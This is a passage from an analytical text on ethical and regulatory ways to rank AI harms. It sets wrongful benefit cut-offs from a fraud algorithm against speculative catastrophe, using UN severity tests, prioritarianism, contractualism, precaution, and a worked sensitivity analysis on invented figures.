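The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) contain the best-known severity test. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them that June, but they create no new obligations in international law. Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with all its harms at once should start with those that are "most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". According to the commentary on Principle 14, severity depends on a harm's scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediable character. A harm is irremediable if nobody can restore the victims to roughly their previous position. The principles give no formula for combining these, so a company must use its own judgement when one harm is graver and another affects more people.

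Neither Principle 24 nor its commentary mentions likelihood. The United Nations text defines human rights risks as a company's potential harmful impacts, so the word "risk" doesn't imply a ranking by likelihood either. Likelihood does matter earlier, when a company with thousands of suppliers decides where to look for harms. It should start where the risk of harm is most significant, for example because of the conditions in which a supplier operates. But once the company has found a severe potential harm, nothing in the text allows it to rank that harm lower because it is improbable.

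Principle 24 ranks actual and potential harms together, so a present harm doesn't come first just because it is present. But a company that has caused or contributed to a harm has a separate duty under Principle 22 to remedy it or help to remedy it, even if a worse potential harm ranks first. The company can't discharge that duty by doing good elsewhere, since the commentary on Principle 11 says that good works don't offset a failure to respect rights.

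One practical argument for leaving likelihood out of the ranking is that the company that might cause a harm usually estimates how likely it is, and a low estimate saves the company money. If severity decides the order, the company gains less by understating the likelihood.

For a company that builds the most advanced AI, a permanent loss of control would come first on every criterion, since it could kill or subjugate everyone and nobody could undo it. For the supplier of the fraud algorithm, wrongful prosecutions would probably come first. Each company judges severity relative to the other harms it has identified, so the test produces a separate ranking for each company, and the regulator can't use it to decide which company to inspect first.

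The test can also give absurd results if it ignores likelihood. Suppose a laboratory has one spare team, which could either prevent an almost certain leak of 50,000 people's medical records or guard against an accident that has a one in a billion chance of killing a million people. Ranking by severity alone puts the accident first, although its expected toll is a thousandth of a death.

A defender can reply that a harm must qualify for assessment before anyone ranks it. Companies are supposed to assess "specific impacts on specific people", which excludes an accident that nobody can connect to the laboratory's work. This requirement removes fanciful harms, but not improbable ones with a known cause. An assessor could set a minimum likelihood and rank everything above it by severity, but she would then need some of the likelihood estimates that the test lets her avoid.

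### Priority to the worse off

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) starts from a choice imagined by Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of benefits, chooses the suburb. Someone who gives priority to the worse off may choose the city, because on this view a benefit matters more when its recipient is badly off.

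Parfit distinguishes giving priority to the worse off from believing in equality. If inequality is bad in itself, then making everyone as badly off as the worst-off person would be an improvement in one respect. For example, if an algorithm wrongly flagged 5 per cent of disabled claimants and 1 per cent of others, the agency could equalise the rates by wrongly flagging more of the others. Nobody would be better off, so priority to the worse off gives the agency no reason to equalise the rates this way.

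The legal scholar Matthew Adler turned this view into a method for policy analysis in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). If person i has well-being wᵢ, the value of an outcome is

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where g rises as well-being rises but gets flatter, which mathematicians call strictly concave. Adler favours

g(w) = w¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ)

with the natural logarithm of w taking its place when γ is 1. The number γ (gamma) sets the strength of the priority. If γ is 0, everybody's gains count equally. If γ is 1, a small gain counts twice as much for someone with half the well-being, and if γ is 2, four times as much.

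The table compares two invented losses. The last three columns show how much each loss reduces W.

| Victim | Well-being before and after | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant whose payment stops | 10 → 8 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Wealthy customer robbed in an AI-assisted theft | 40 → 35 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.13 |

The theft is worse at the first two values of γ, and the stopped payment is worse at the third. An assessor who gives priority to the worse off therefore can't rank the two harms without deciding how much priority to give.

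This weighting usually raises the rank of present harms such as stopped benefit payments, which fall on people who are already poor. It would also reduce the force of Beckstead's argument for saving lives in rich countries, because much of the extra innovation he mentions would benefit people who are well off. But if γ is 1, a small loss to someone ten times worse off counts ten times as much, which can't make up for a thousandfold difference in expected harm.

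Giving priority to the worst off can also raise the rank of speculative harms. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the poorest people too. If the assessor measures well-being over a whole life, a child who dies at six is among the worst-off people. Future people might get extra weight if a catastrophe left them miserable, but less weight if they will be richer than we are.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve objected in 2009 that the priority view goes wrong when only one person is involved. Suppose an illness will leave a woman at a well-being of either 20 or 80, with equal chances. One medicine would add 10 points in the bad case, and another would add 11 in the good case. She must choose before she knows which case she is in. The second medicine gives her the better prospect, but a strong enough priority weighting favours the first, even though fairness to others can't justify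 that choice when nobody else is affected.

A defender can reply that a doctor may reasonably care more about sparing a patient the worst outcome than about her average outcome. Even if this reply fails, the objection has less force for a regulator, whose choices nearly always set some people's interests against others'. Opinion on the theory remains divided. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy defends its central idea, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, but argues that the theory built on it fails.

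### Duties of repair

Priority to the worse off depends on how badly off a person is, whatever the reason, whereas a duty of repair depends on who caused the harm or profited from it. A claimant with a comfortable income is therefore still owed a refund if the agency stopped her payment by mistake.

Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing about climate change, distinguishes two arguments for such duties. The first is that people should clean up their own mess, as in the rule that polluters pay, so rich countries owe compensation for the damage their past emissions cause. The second treats the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide as a common resource. Rich countries used up most of it, so they owe something to countries that can no longer use their share, even if those countries suffer no further damage. A country could owe compensation on both grounds.

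The first argument applies directly to the fraud algorithm. The agency stopped the payments and the supplier earned money from a faulty product, so both owe the claimants a debt that they should repay before starting new projects. The case is weaker for people who profited without doing anything wrong, such as taxpayers whose bills fell slightly because the agency paid out less. They may owe back what they gained, but they are hardly to blame for the evictions.

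A claim to repair is hard to apply to speculative harms. There are no victims to compensate yet, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to pay or receive compensation. Even if a catastrophe killed a million people, the damages could be many times what the responsible company could pay, and it would have little reason to fear the rest. The threat of compensation is therefore a poor way to prevent the largest harms, so governments need to set safety requirements beforehand.

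Repairing past harm and preventing a larger harm to others compete for money mainly when the same organisation has to pay for both. Here the agency and its supplier owe the refunds, so the regulator can order them to pay without giving up her budget for catastrophes. If one organisation does have to pay for both, repair should usually come first, since the money is a debt. But it would be hard to defend repaying a small debt on time if that delayed prevention and people died as a result.

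### Comparing individual complaints

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a different way of being fair. Under his theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We test a principle by comparing individuals' complaints against it one at a time. In his example, a man called Jones is trapped by fallen equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. No viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, so the station has to rescue him, however many viewers there are.

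Adding up the viewers' disappointment would give a different answer, because with enough viewers the total would outweigh the harm to Jones. Contractualists reject this sum because no one person experiences the total, and each viewer misses only 15 minutes of football.

Never adding complaints together also has odd results. If we can save either one person from death or ten others from paralysis from the neck down, it seems wrong to ignore that there are ten. Voorhoeve's theory of limited aggregation lets numbers count in such cases. The decision-maker adds up only the relevant complaints, those strong enough compared with the strongest complaint on the other side, and gives stronger ones more weight. For Voorhoeve, relevance depends on how far people may put themselves first. You may refuse to save a stranger's life if doing so would leave you paralysed, so paralysis is relevant to death.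 A headache would not justify refusing, so headaches never count against a death.

This gives claimants strong protection. Suppose the fraud algorithm saves each of 10 million taxpayers £2 a year and makes one family homeless. The taxpayers gain £20 million in total, but none could reasonably refuse to give up £2 to keep a family in its home. On Voorhoeve's view, the £20 million doesn't count against the family's complaint.

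### Before and after the outcome is known

Contractualists disagree about how to judge a risk. Ex ante contractualists compare each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Ex post contractualists compare the complaints people would have in each possible outcome, usually discounting them by how unlikely that outcome is.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) uses a case about vaccines to defend an ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them, and the government can produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. A parent would probably want the second for her own child, so nobody has much to complain about beforehand. But about 1,000 children will die if the government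 chooses the second vaccine. Ex post, the children who die have a much stronger complaint than children with a paralysed leg would, which favours the first vaccine.

Most people choose the second, as Frick does. An ex post rule could also forbid ordinary activities, such as flying planes over houses, because someone may eventually die. But suppose everyone benefits from an activity and bears the same small risk, so the ex ante view justifies it in advance. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this view then can't explain why the people eventually injured should be compensated. If so, anyone who accepts the ex ante view needs a separate duty of repair.

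The fraud algorithm probably fails even the ex ante test, because people with irregular income are much more likely than others to lose their payments. The agency could discover this from its own files, so it can't justify the system to a cleaner who works irregular hours by saying that the average claimant runs little risk.

### The complaints of future people

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses these ideas against the argument that the size of the future gives existential risk priority. Her example is a philanthropist called Arthur who can pay for one of two things:

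- A treatment that would almost certainly save ten patients, who will otherwise die.
- AI security research that would halve a country's risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, from one in a million to five in ten million. The catastrophe would kill all 100 million people who live there.

The research saves 50 lives in expectation and the treatment saves ten. Ranked by expected harm, the research wins easily.

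On the ex ante view, each patient escapes almost certain death, and each member of the public gets a reduction in risk of one in two million. Curran argues that the public's complaints are too small to be relevant to the patients', so adding up 100 million of them is no better than adding up headaches. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. He would be wrong not to cross, even though he runs a tiny risk of being hit. It is wrong to put tiny risks to oneself ahead of someone else's likely death, so those risks fail Voorhoeve's test.

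Curran concludes that the patients also come first on the ex post view, which counts the people who would actually die. This view would help Arthur justify the research if the deaths were independent, as they are in road accidents. About 100 people would then die without the research and about 50 with it, and Arthur could tell the patients that he had let ten people die to save about 50. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or nobody, and Arthur can be almost certain that the research will save no one. Each of the 100 million possible deaths is therefore discounted by 99.99995 per cent.

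Her argument depends on how little anyone can do to change the distant future, not on future people mattering less or on doubts about whether people who may never exist can have complaints. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* likewise argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

Curran argues that the strength of a complaint depends on how much Arthur can reduce the risk. Her argument therefore still applies if, as a critic might say, many of the risks that worry longtermists are much larger than one in a million. If a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening but Arthur can lower this by only one in two million, the complaints are as weak as before. Curran makes an exception for actions with reliable long-term effects, such as leaving money in trust, and allows that future people may deserve more weight if they will be very badly off.

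Another critic might compare the harms first and discount for probability afterwards. A possible death would then be relevant to a certain one, and Arthur could add up all 100 million. Curran answers with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a minute risk from a falling plane. If relevance were judged before discounting, the passengers' time could never count against a possible death, and the airline couldn't use the route however safe it was.

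Curran admits that the argument seems to rule out much ordinary work on natural disasters, since a flood barrier may also have only a small chance of saving anyone. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject limits on aggregation. She suggests there may be no consistent theory that both protects people like Jones and allows us to guard against catastrophes.

Her conclusion also applies less clearly to the regulator than to Arthur, whose choice involves deaths on both sides. Suppose preparing for a catastrophe would lower the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 5 million people, and the audit would prevent claimants from losing a month's rent. People have to accept a tiny risk to save a choking child, but few would say anyone must accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to save a stranger's rent money. The 5 million complaints would probably be relevant, and the regulator could add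 them up. The regulator would have to reconsider if losing the rent usually led to prison or homelessness.

### Identified and statistical victims

An identified victim is someone we can single out now, such as a miner trapped underground or a claimant whose payment has stopped. A statistical victim is someone we expect to be harmed but cannot yet identify. People often give far more to rescue the trapped miner than to prevent several future deaths in other mines.

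The ex ante view partly justifies this. The trapped miner has the strongest complaint because he faces almost certain death, while each of the others faces a small risk. Zameska gives another reason in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. Contractualists want to be able to justify their actions to actual people, so Zameska argues that standpoints we know belong to an actual person must take priority over those that may belong to nobody. This conflicts with the principle that we should treat cases alike if they have the same expected number of victims.

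The best counterargument is that statistical victims are just as real when the harm happens. If a mine will kill one of its 1,000 workers next year, someone with a family will die, and not knowing his name doesn't make his death any less bad. Favouring identified victims also rewards publicity, since claimants with an association and a lawyer are easier to identify than those who think they filled in a form wrongly.

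The weight a possible harm deserves depends heavily on whether it will have any victims. If the algorithm is almost certain to stop at least 2,000 payments by mistake next year, there will be people with real complaints, and the regulator should treat them much like the claimants already in her files. A catastrophe with a one in a million chance of happening will most likely have no victims. Curran and Zameska give reasons to discount complaints about such unlikely harms, but those reasons are much weaker against a programme that is nearly certain to save somebody.

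### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy and allows governments to act against a serious threat before anyone has established how likely it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of the harm the principle should prevent. Regulators disregarded early warnings because there was no proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

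In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, goes further. It says that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof.

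Philosophers have tried to turn this into a decision rule. One candidate is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it can be far too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better by 1, even though the second option's best outcome is better by 8.

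Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet conditions he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. In the fuller version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, there are four:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are very unreliable.
2. The decision-makers care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
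3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner argued in 2004 that climate change plausibly meets the conditions. Its worst effects could be catastrophic, their probabilities were partly unknown, and a widely accepted estimate put the cost of stabilising emissions at "only" 2 per cent of world production.

AI catastrophes fit the conditions less well. Expert estimates of their probability differ enormously, and human extinction is obviously unacceptable, but people disagree about whether it is realistic. This matters because, according to Hopster, all scholars of the principle seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility. People also disagree about the second condition, since anyone who expects advanced AI to cure diseases cares about the gains from building it. The condition clearly fails for the regulator, because preparing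 for the catastrophe would mean giving up the audit, and claimants care a lot about their rent.

Minimax regret is a rival to maximin that sounds just as cautious. It selects the option that would leave you closest to the best you could have done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink from it. Hansson values the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

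| | The chemical would save the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake will die anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is better because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Under minimax regret, adding the chemical is better because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. An official who says she will "take precautions" could mean either rule.

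### When precaution forbids every option

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing. Precautions carry risks too, so a rule against risky actions forbids the precautions as well. Suppose a government considers delaying AI agents that find and repair faults in software. Releasing them might lead to attacks that nobody can control, but delaying them might leave hospitals exposed to criminals who already have similar tools. A principle that forbids any action posing a serious and scientifically plausible threat would forbid both releasing the agents and delaying them. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they concentrate on one danger and forget the others.

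Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, presents this as half of a dilemma. The strong version contradicts itself, and no reasonable person denies the weak version, that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction. Requiring a minimum amount of evidence doesn't solve the problem, because the harms of the precaution may meet the same standard. Steel also thinks that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to work and has almost no downsides, nearly every rule recommends it, so we learn little about hard trade-offs from the case. Gardiner could answer that many disputes about precaution are about whether the conditions hold, so the conditions are worth stating. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule and points to the variety of precautions that navigators use.

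Steel's own solution is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that meets this requirement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel's procedure is for the decision-maker to choose a safety target, then look for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle stops contradicting itself.

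For the software agents, the target might be to avoid any event that kills 10,000 people. If a conceivable story of such an event is enough evidence, the principle forbids both release and delay, because someone could imagine either one causing it. Suppose the government instead requires a mechanism that researchers have seen working on a smaller scale. The attack on Hugging Face might then count as evidence against releasing the agents without tests. A two-week delay for testing would be allowed if nobody could produce similar evidence that it would kill 10,000 people, but a two-year ban might not be.

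This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction. It leaves a lot to judgement, since the result depends on the target, on how people describe the threat and on what counts as the same mechanism at a smaller scale. It also doesn't help when the evidence for both dangers is equally strong, because both will then meet the same standards.

### How both communities invoke precaution

People worried about speculative catastrophes often use precautionary reasoning without calling it that. The 2023 open letter said laboratories should develop powerful AI systems only once they are confident the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Like the Wingspread Statement, this puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

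People concerned with present harms use the same reasoning when the evidence of injury is contested. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on AI systems that seriously endanger human rights until adequate safeguards were in place. In the benefits case, the agency may insist that nobody has proved the algorithm is at fault, but a claimants' association can answer that the agency holds the files and should stop cutting off payments automatically until it shows the decisions are sound. Similarly, parents have sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who confided in chatbots, and it can take years to establish what part a chatbot played in a death.

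The agency can also invoke precaution by warning that fraud will rise if it suspends the algorithm. Proportionality helps here because it directs attention to cheaper measures. For example, a caseworker could check each file before a payment stops, which would protect claimants at modest cost and still catch most of the fraud.

Precaution is less useful for choosing between the regulator's two programmes, because leaving out either one could cause irreversible damage, whether to the country or to a family that loses its home. The principle works better as a condition on the companies and agencies that create the risk. The regulator could require the supplier to demonstrate its error rates and an AI laboratory to show that it can shut down its agents. The supplier and the laboratory would pay for most of the evidence, so she could require both demonstrations without taking much from either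 programme.

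## One list of harms ranked by different rules

An assessor can see how much the choice of rule matters by applying several rules to the same list. Suppose a government asks her to rank four harms from AI over the next five years in a country of 50 million people. All figures in this example are invented.

The assessor counts a death as 1 unit and a wrongful benefit cut-off as 0.02 units, so 50 cut-offs count as much as one death. A fraud algorithm will certainly stop payments to 20,000 honest claimants. A triage tool, which decides how soon hospital patients see a doctor, probably has a fault that will kill 250 of them. Criminals may use AI to attack hospitals and the power supply, and an AI catastrophe may kill everyone. For now, the assessor counts only the country's own residents.

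| Harm | Likelihood | People harmed if it happens | Units each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrongful cut-offs | 1 | 20,000 of 2 million claimants | 0.02 | 1 × 20,000 × 0.02 = 400 |
| B. Faulty triage tool | 0.8 | 250 of 500,000 patients | 1 | 0.8 × 250 × 1 = 200 |
| C. Attack on hospitals and power | 0.05 | 10,000 of 50 million residents | 1 | 0.05 × 10,000 × 1 = 500 |
| D. Catastrophe | 0.0001 | All 50 million residents | 1 | 0.0001 × 50 million × 1 = 5,000 |

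The likelihood of D is only a working figure. The assessor thinks it could be anywhere from 0.000001 (one in a million) to 0.01 (one in a hundred).

### Five rules and five orders

The table below ranks the four harms by expected harm and by four other rules.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 400 | 200 | 500 | 5,000 | D, C, A, B |
| Expected harm, with A and B weighted by 3 | 1,200 | 600 | 500 | 5,000 | D, A, B, C |
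| Worst outcome first (deaths) | 0 | 250 | 10,000 | 50 million | D, C, B, A |
| Largest individual risk | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | B, A, D, C |
| Harm averted for equal budgets | 320 | 100 | 50 | 25 | A, B, C, D |

Every pair of harms changes places at least once, and the orders for worst outcome and harm averted are exact opposites.

The second rule gives priority to the worse off. Most victims of A and B are badly off, while C and D would harm rich and poor alike, so the assessor multiplies A and B by 3, which moves the attack from second place to last. Any weight between 2.5 and 12.5 gives the same order.

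Official guidance offers some support for a weight of 3. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes that the value of an extra pound falls in proportion to income, so a pound is worth three times as much to someone with a third of the income. Because that assumption is about money, it may justify the weight for a stopped payment, but it doesn't show that a poor patient's death is three times as bad as a rich patient's. If the assessor weights only A, the attack stays ahead of the triage tool and the order is D, A, C, B.

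Ranking by worst outcome compares what would happen if each harm occurred, regardless of likelihood. A comes last because nobody dies. If the assessor counted units instead of deaths, A would rank above B, with 400 units to B's 250.

To find the largest individual risk, she calculates the expected loss for one member of the group most exposed to each harm. A claimant has a 1 in 100 chance of losing 0.02 units, an expected loss of 0.0002. A patient's expected loss is 0.8 × 250 ÷ 500,000, or 0.0004. Under this rule, she compares people's complaints one at a time, so the catastrophe gets no extra weight for killing 50 million people at once.

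### Ranking by harm averted

The last rule ranks programmes instead of harms. Suppose the same budget would cut A by 80 per cent, B by 50, C by 10 or D by 0.5. The agency can prevent most wrongful cut-offs by having a caseworker check each file, but nobody knows a reliable way to prevent the catastrophe. The budget would then avert 320 units of harm from A (80 per cent of 400) and only 25 from D (0.5 per cent of 5,000).

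These figures apply only to the first budget. Once that budget has removed 320 of A's 400 units, a second could remove at most the remaining 80, so the triage tool would come next.

According to Saeri and colleagues, the risk management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to prioritise risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. In this example, D would get 82 per cent of the effort, although each budget spent on D would avert less than a tenth of the harm averted by the first budget spent on A. Expected harm is a good guide to where a solution would be most valuable, but it doesn't show whether anyone has a solution.

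Forecasters also distinguish between the size of a risk and the value of spending more on it. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent and of an AI catastrophe at 2.13 per cent, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers. Yet when they divided an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, they gave AI the largest share. When they divided $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending on these risks, the largest share in their final answers went to nuclear risk.

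Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may have favoured AI because they thought it was underfunded. But they also thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, which could explain why they favoured it when the money was for existential risk.

### Where the order changes

In a sensitivity analysis, the assessor changes one input at a time to see whether the ranking changes. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has chapters on this and on switching values, the input values at which a conclusion reverses. The assessor starts with D because its likelihood is the most uncertain.

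| Likelihood of D | Expected harm | Place by expected harm | Harm averted | Place by harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 50 | Last | 0.25 | Last |
| 0.00001 | 500 | Tied with C for first | 2.5 | Last |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | First | 25 | Last |
| 0.00128 | 64,000 | First | 320 | Tied with A for first |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | First | 2,500 | First |

D therefore ranks below C in expected harm if its likelihood is under one in 100,000. It ranks above A in harm averted only if its likelihood is above about one in 780.

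Real forecasts fall on both sides of the first switching value. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.000001, and the median AI expert put it at 0.0002. D ranks last in expected harm under the superforecaster figure and first under the expert figure. But both figures are below 0.0013, so the two groups could still agree to fund the programme against wrongful cut-offs first. Both forecasts predate the latest models, and newer forecasts could be higher.

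The assessor's choice of working figure also affects the result. Her 0.0001 is the middle of the range by ratio, 100 times the bottom and a hundredth of the top, but the average can be much higher. If she thinks the true likelihood is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of the range, the average is about 0.0011, because the top step contributes most of the total. Expected harm should use this average, which raises D's harm averted from 25 to about 270 and moves D from last place to second, just behind A.

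The 0.5 per cent cut is at least as uncertain as the likelihood. At a likelihood of 0.0001, the programme would have to cut D by 6.4 per cent to match A. Whatever the likelihood, it has to lower the chance of catastrophe by 6.4 in a million to do so. A critic who doubts that the programme would achieve even a 0.5 per cent cut can therefore reject it without disputing the likelihood.

The assessor puts C's likelihood at 0.05, but even a drop to just under 0.04 would place it below A in expected harm. She can compare her figures with a similar official scenario. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the British government puts the likelihood of a serious cyberattack on water infrastructure at 5 to 25 per cent, with up to 200 deaths. The government assesses malicious risks over two years, so if the risk stays constant, the likelihood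 over five years is 12 to 51 per cent, which gives at most about 100 expected deaths. An attack of that size would come last in expected harm. The assessor's attack also hits hospitals and the power supply, so a higher toll is plausible, but she needs to explain why hers is 50 times higher.

A standard risk matrix would not show most of this. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gives the top fatality score to any event with more than 1,000 deaths, so C and D would score the same even though D kills 5,000 times as many people. The lowest likelihood band in the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) is anything under 0.2 per cent. Both of D's switching values fall inside that band, so D's likelihood could pass either one without moving D on the matrix.

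D would probably not be on the matrix. The British government plans for the worst plausible version of each risk after excluding "highly unlikely extremes", and assesses AI's evolving impact separately as a chronic risk. That is reasonable for planning emergency services, but D's absence from the register wouldn't mean that the government has judged it unimportant.

### Foreigners and future people

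So far the assessor has counted only people now living in the country. Suppose she adds 10 billion future lives to D, about a century's worth of people worldwide. Its severity rises from 50 million to 10.05 billion units. Even at a likelihood of one in a million, its expected harm is 10,050 units, about 20 times that of the attack, so no plausible forecast would stop D from ranking first in expected harm across the whole range of likelihoods.

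D's rank by harm averted depends on its likelihood. At the working figure of 0.0001, or 100 in a million, a 0.5 per cent cut averts 5,025 units with future lives included, and D comes first. At one in a million, the same cut averts about 50 units, compared with 320 for A. D overtakes A at about 6.4 in a million.

Counting people in other countries has almost the same effect on the ranking as counting future people. If the catastrophe kills all 8 billion people now alive, its expected harm is at least 8,000 deaths at any probability in the range, so it again ranks first.

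Real rankings also change depending on whom and what they include. HTN's *NHSE board places cyber at higher risk* (2026) reports that the board of NHS England, which runs the English health service, ranked a cyber incident above a pandemic. The British government gives a future pandemic its top impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. But NHS England was ranking risks to its own organisation and took into account the precautions already in place, so neither ranking shows that the other is wrong.

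### How bad is a stopped payment?

The figure of 0.02 units for a cut-off is a judgement, possibly made by officials who have never claimed benefits. Claimants might rate the same loss at 0.1 units.

| Rule | A at 0.02 units | A at 0.1 units |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 400, third | 2,000, second |
| Expected harm, with A and B weighted by 3 | 1,200, second | 6,000, first |
| Worst outcome first (deaths) | 0, last | 0, last |
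| Largest individual risk | 0.0002, second | 0.001, first |
| Harm averted for equal budgets | 320, first | 1,600, first |

A much smaller change would already alter the first row, because A overtakes C in expected harm at 0.025 units.

There is some evidence that people who don't claim benefits misjudge what claimants want. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (*False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, 2024) asked 987 people in the United States and 1,462 in the United Kingdom to choose between a public servant and an AI program that would decide benefit claims faster but wrongly reject more of them. On a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), claimants scored about six points lower than non-claimants in both countries.

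In the British study, some participants predicted the other group's answers and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 4.2 points, while claimants' predictions of non-claimants' answers were about right. The researchers found no evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they knew a claimant or had once claimed other benefits themselves. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) reached the same conclusions in the published version, *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, which had 3,249 participants.

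This is a good reason to ask claimants rather than guess, and it suggests that 0.02 may be too low. But it doesn't support a fivefold increase, because a gap of six points out of 100 is modest and the question was about accepting an AI system, not about how bad a cut-off is. British participants slightly preferred a public servant even when the AI was just as fast and accurate, so errors don't explain all of the reluctance.

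The assessor can test the rating by asking claimants what risk of death they would accept to avoid a cut-off. A rating of 0.1 units implies they would accept a 1 in 10 risk, and 0.02 units a 1 in 50 risk. If few would accept either, both ratings are probably too high for a typical cut-off, though perhaps not for one that leaves a family homeless. She should also check whether the rating is already higher because money matters more to poor people. If it is, multiplying it by 3 for the same reason counts the claimants' poverty twice.

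### Probabilities, values and tractability

Changing one input at a time also shows what two officials disagree about. If one uses the superforecasters' estimate for D and the other uses the experts', they disagree about how likely D is.

Assessors disagree about values if they differ over whether to weight A and B by 3, whether to count future people, or whether one person's large risk matters more than many people's small ones. Rating a cut-off involves both facts and values, because officials can find out how many families lose their homes but still have to judge how bad that is compared with a death.

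Tractability, meaning how far a given budget would reduce a harm, is a question of fact about programmes, but it is easy to mistake for one of the other two. An official who funds the programme against wrongful cut-offs may agree that D has the largest expected harm but think that nobody yet knows how to reduce it much. To others, she may seem indifferent to extinction or certain that it won't happen. She could be persuaded by evidence that a programme against D works, but not by an argument about the value of future generations.

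### Reporting a ranking that depends on the rule

If the assessor combines the rankings by averaging each harm's place, the result depends on which rules she includes. With all five rules, D comes first with an average place of 2.0, compared with 2.4 for A, but A comes first if she leaves out the worst-outcome rule. The average also represents a view that nobody in the dispute holds.

HM Treasury has moved away from single scores in its own decisions. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) says that it doesn't simply rank projects with different objectives by their ratio of benefits to costs. HM Treasury's *New Green Book* promises ministers a more rounded assessment in place of "one headline number". That is sensible, but five orders and no explanation would leave a minister free to pick whichever suits her. A more useful report says what she would have to believe to choose each programme:

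- **Wrongful cut-offs first:** the aim is to avert the most harm to residents with the next budget. This changes if the catastrophe is likelier than about 1 in 780, or if the programme against it would cut its likelihood by more than 6.4 per cent.
- **Triage tool first:** the people facing the largest individual risk should come first. This changes if a cut-off is worse than 0.04 units.
- **Catastrophe first:** the aim is to avert the most harm, and foreigners or future people count as much as residents. This also requires some confidence that the programme would achieve its 0.5 per cent cut.

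At the working figures, the attack does not rank first under any of the five rules. The report should still give its switching values, because the attack would rank first by expected harm if the probability of the catastrophe were below one in 100,000.

The report should also record who set the values. Ideally, ministers choose the rule and publish their reasons before they see the figures, so that nobody can pick a rule because it favours a particular programme. If they change the rule afterwards, the report should include the rankings under both rules.

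## What laws, standards and company policies require

Laws and standards already require many organisations to assess the harms of AI, so ministers and regulators aren't completely free to choose how those harms are ranked. An assessor needs to know which harms each law or standard requires her to assess, how she must rank them, and whether she must consult affected communities. Most are much more specific about which harms to assess than about ranking or consultation.

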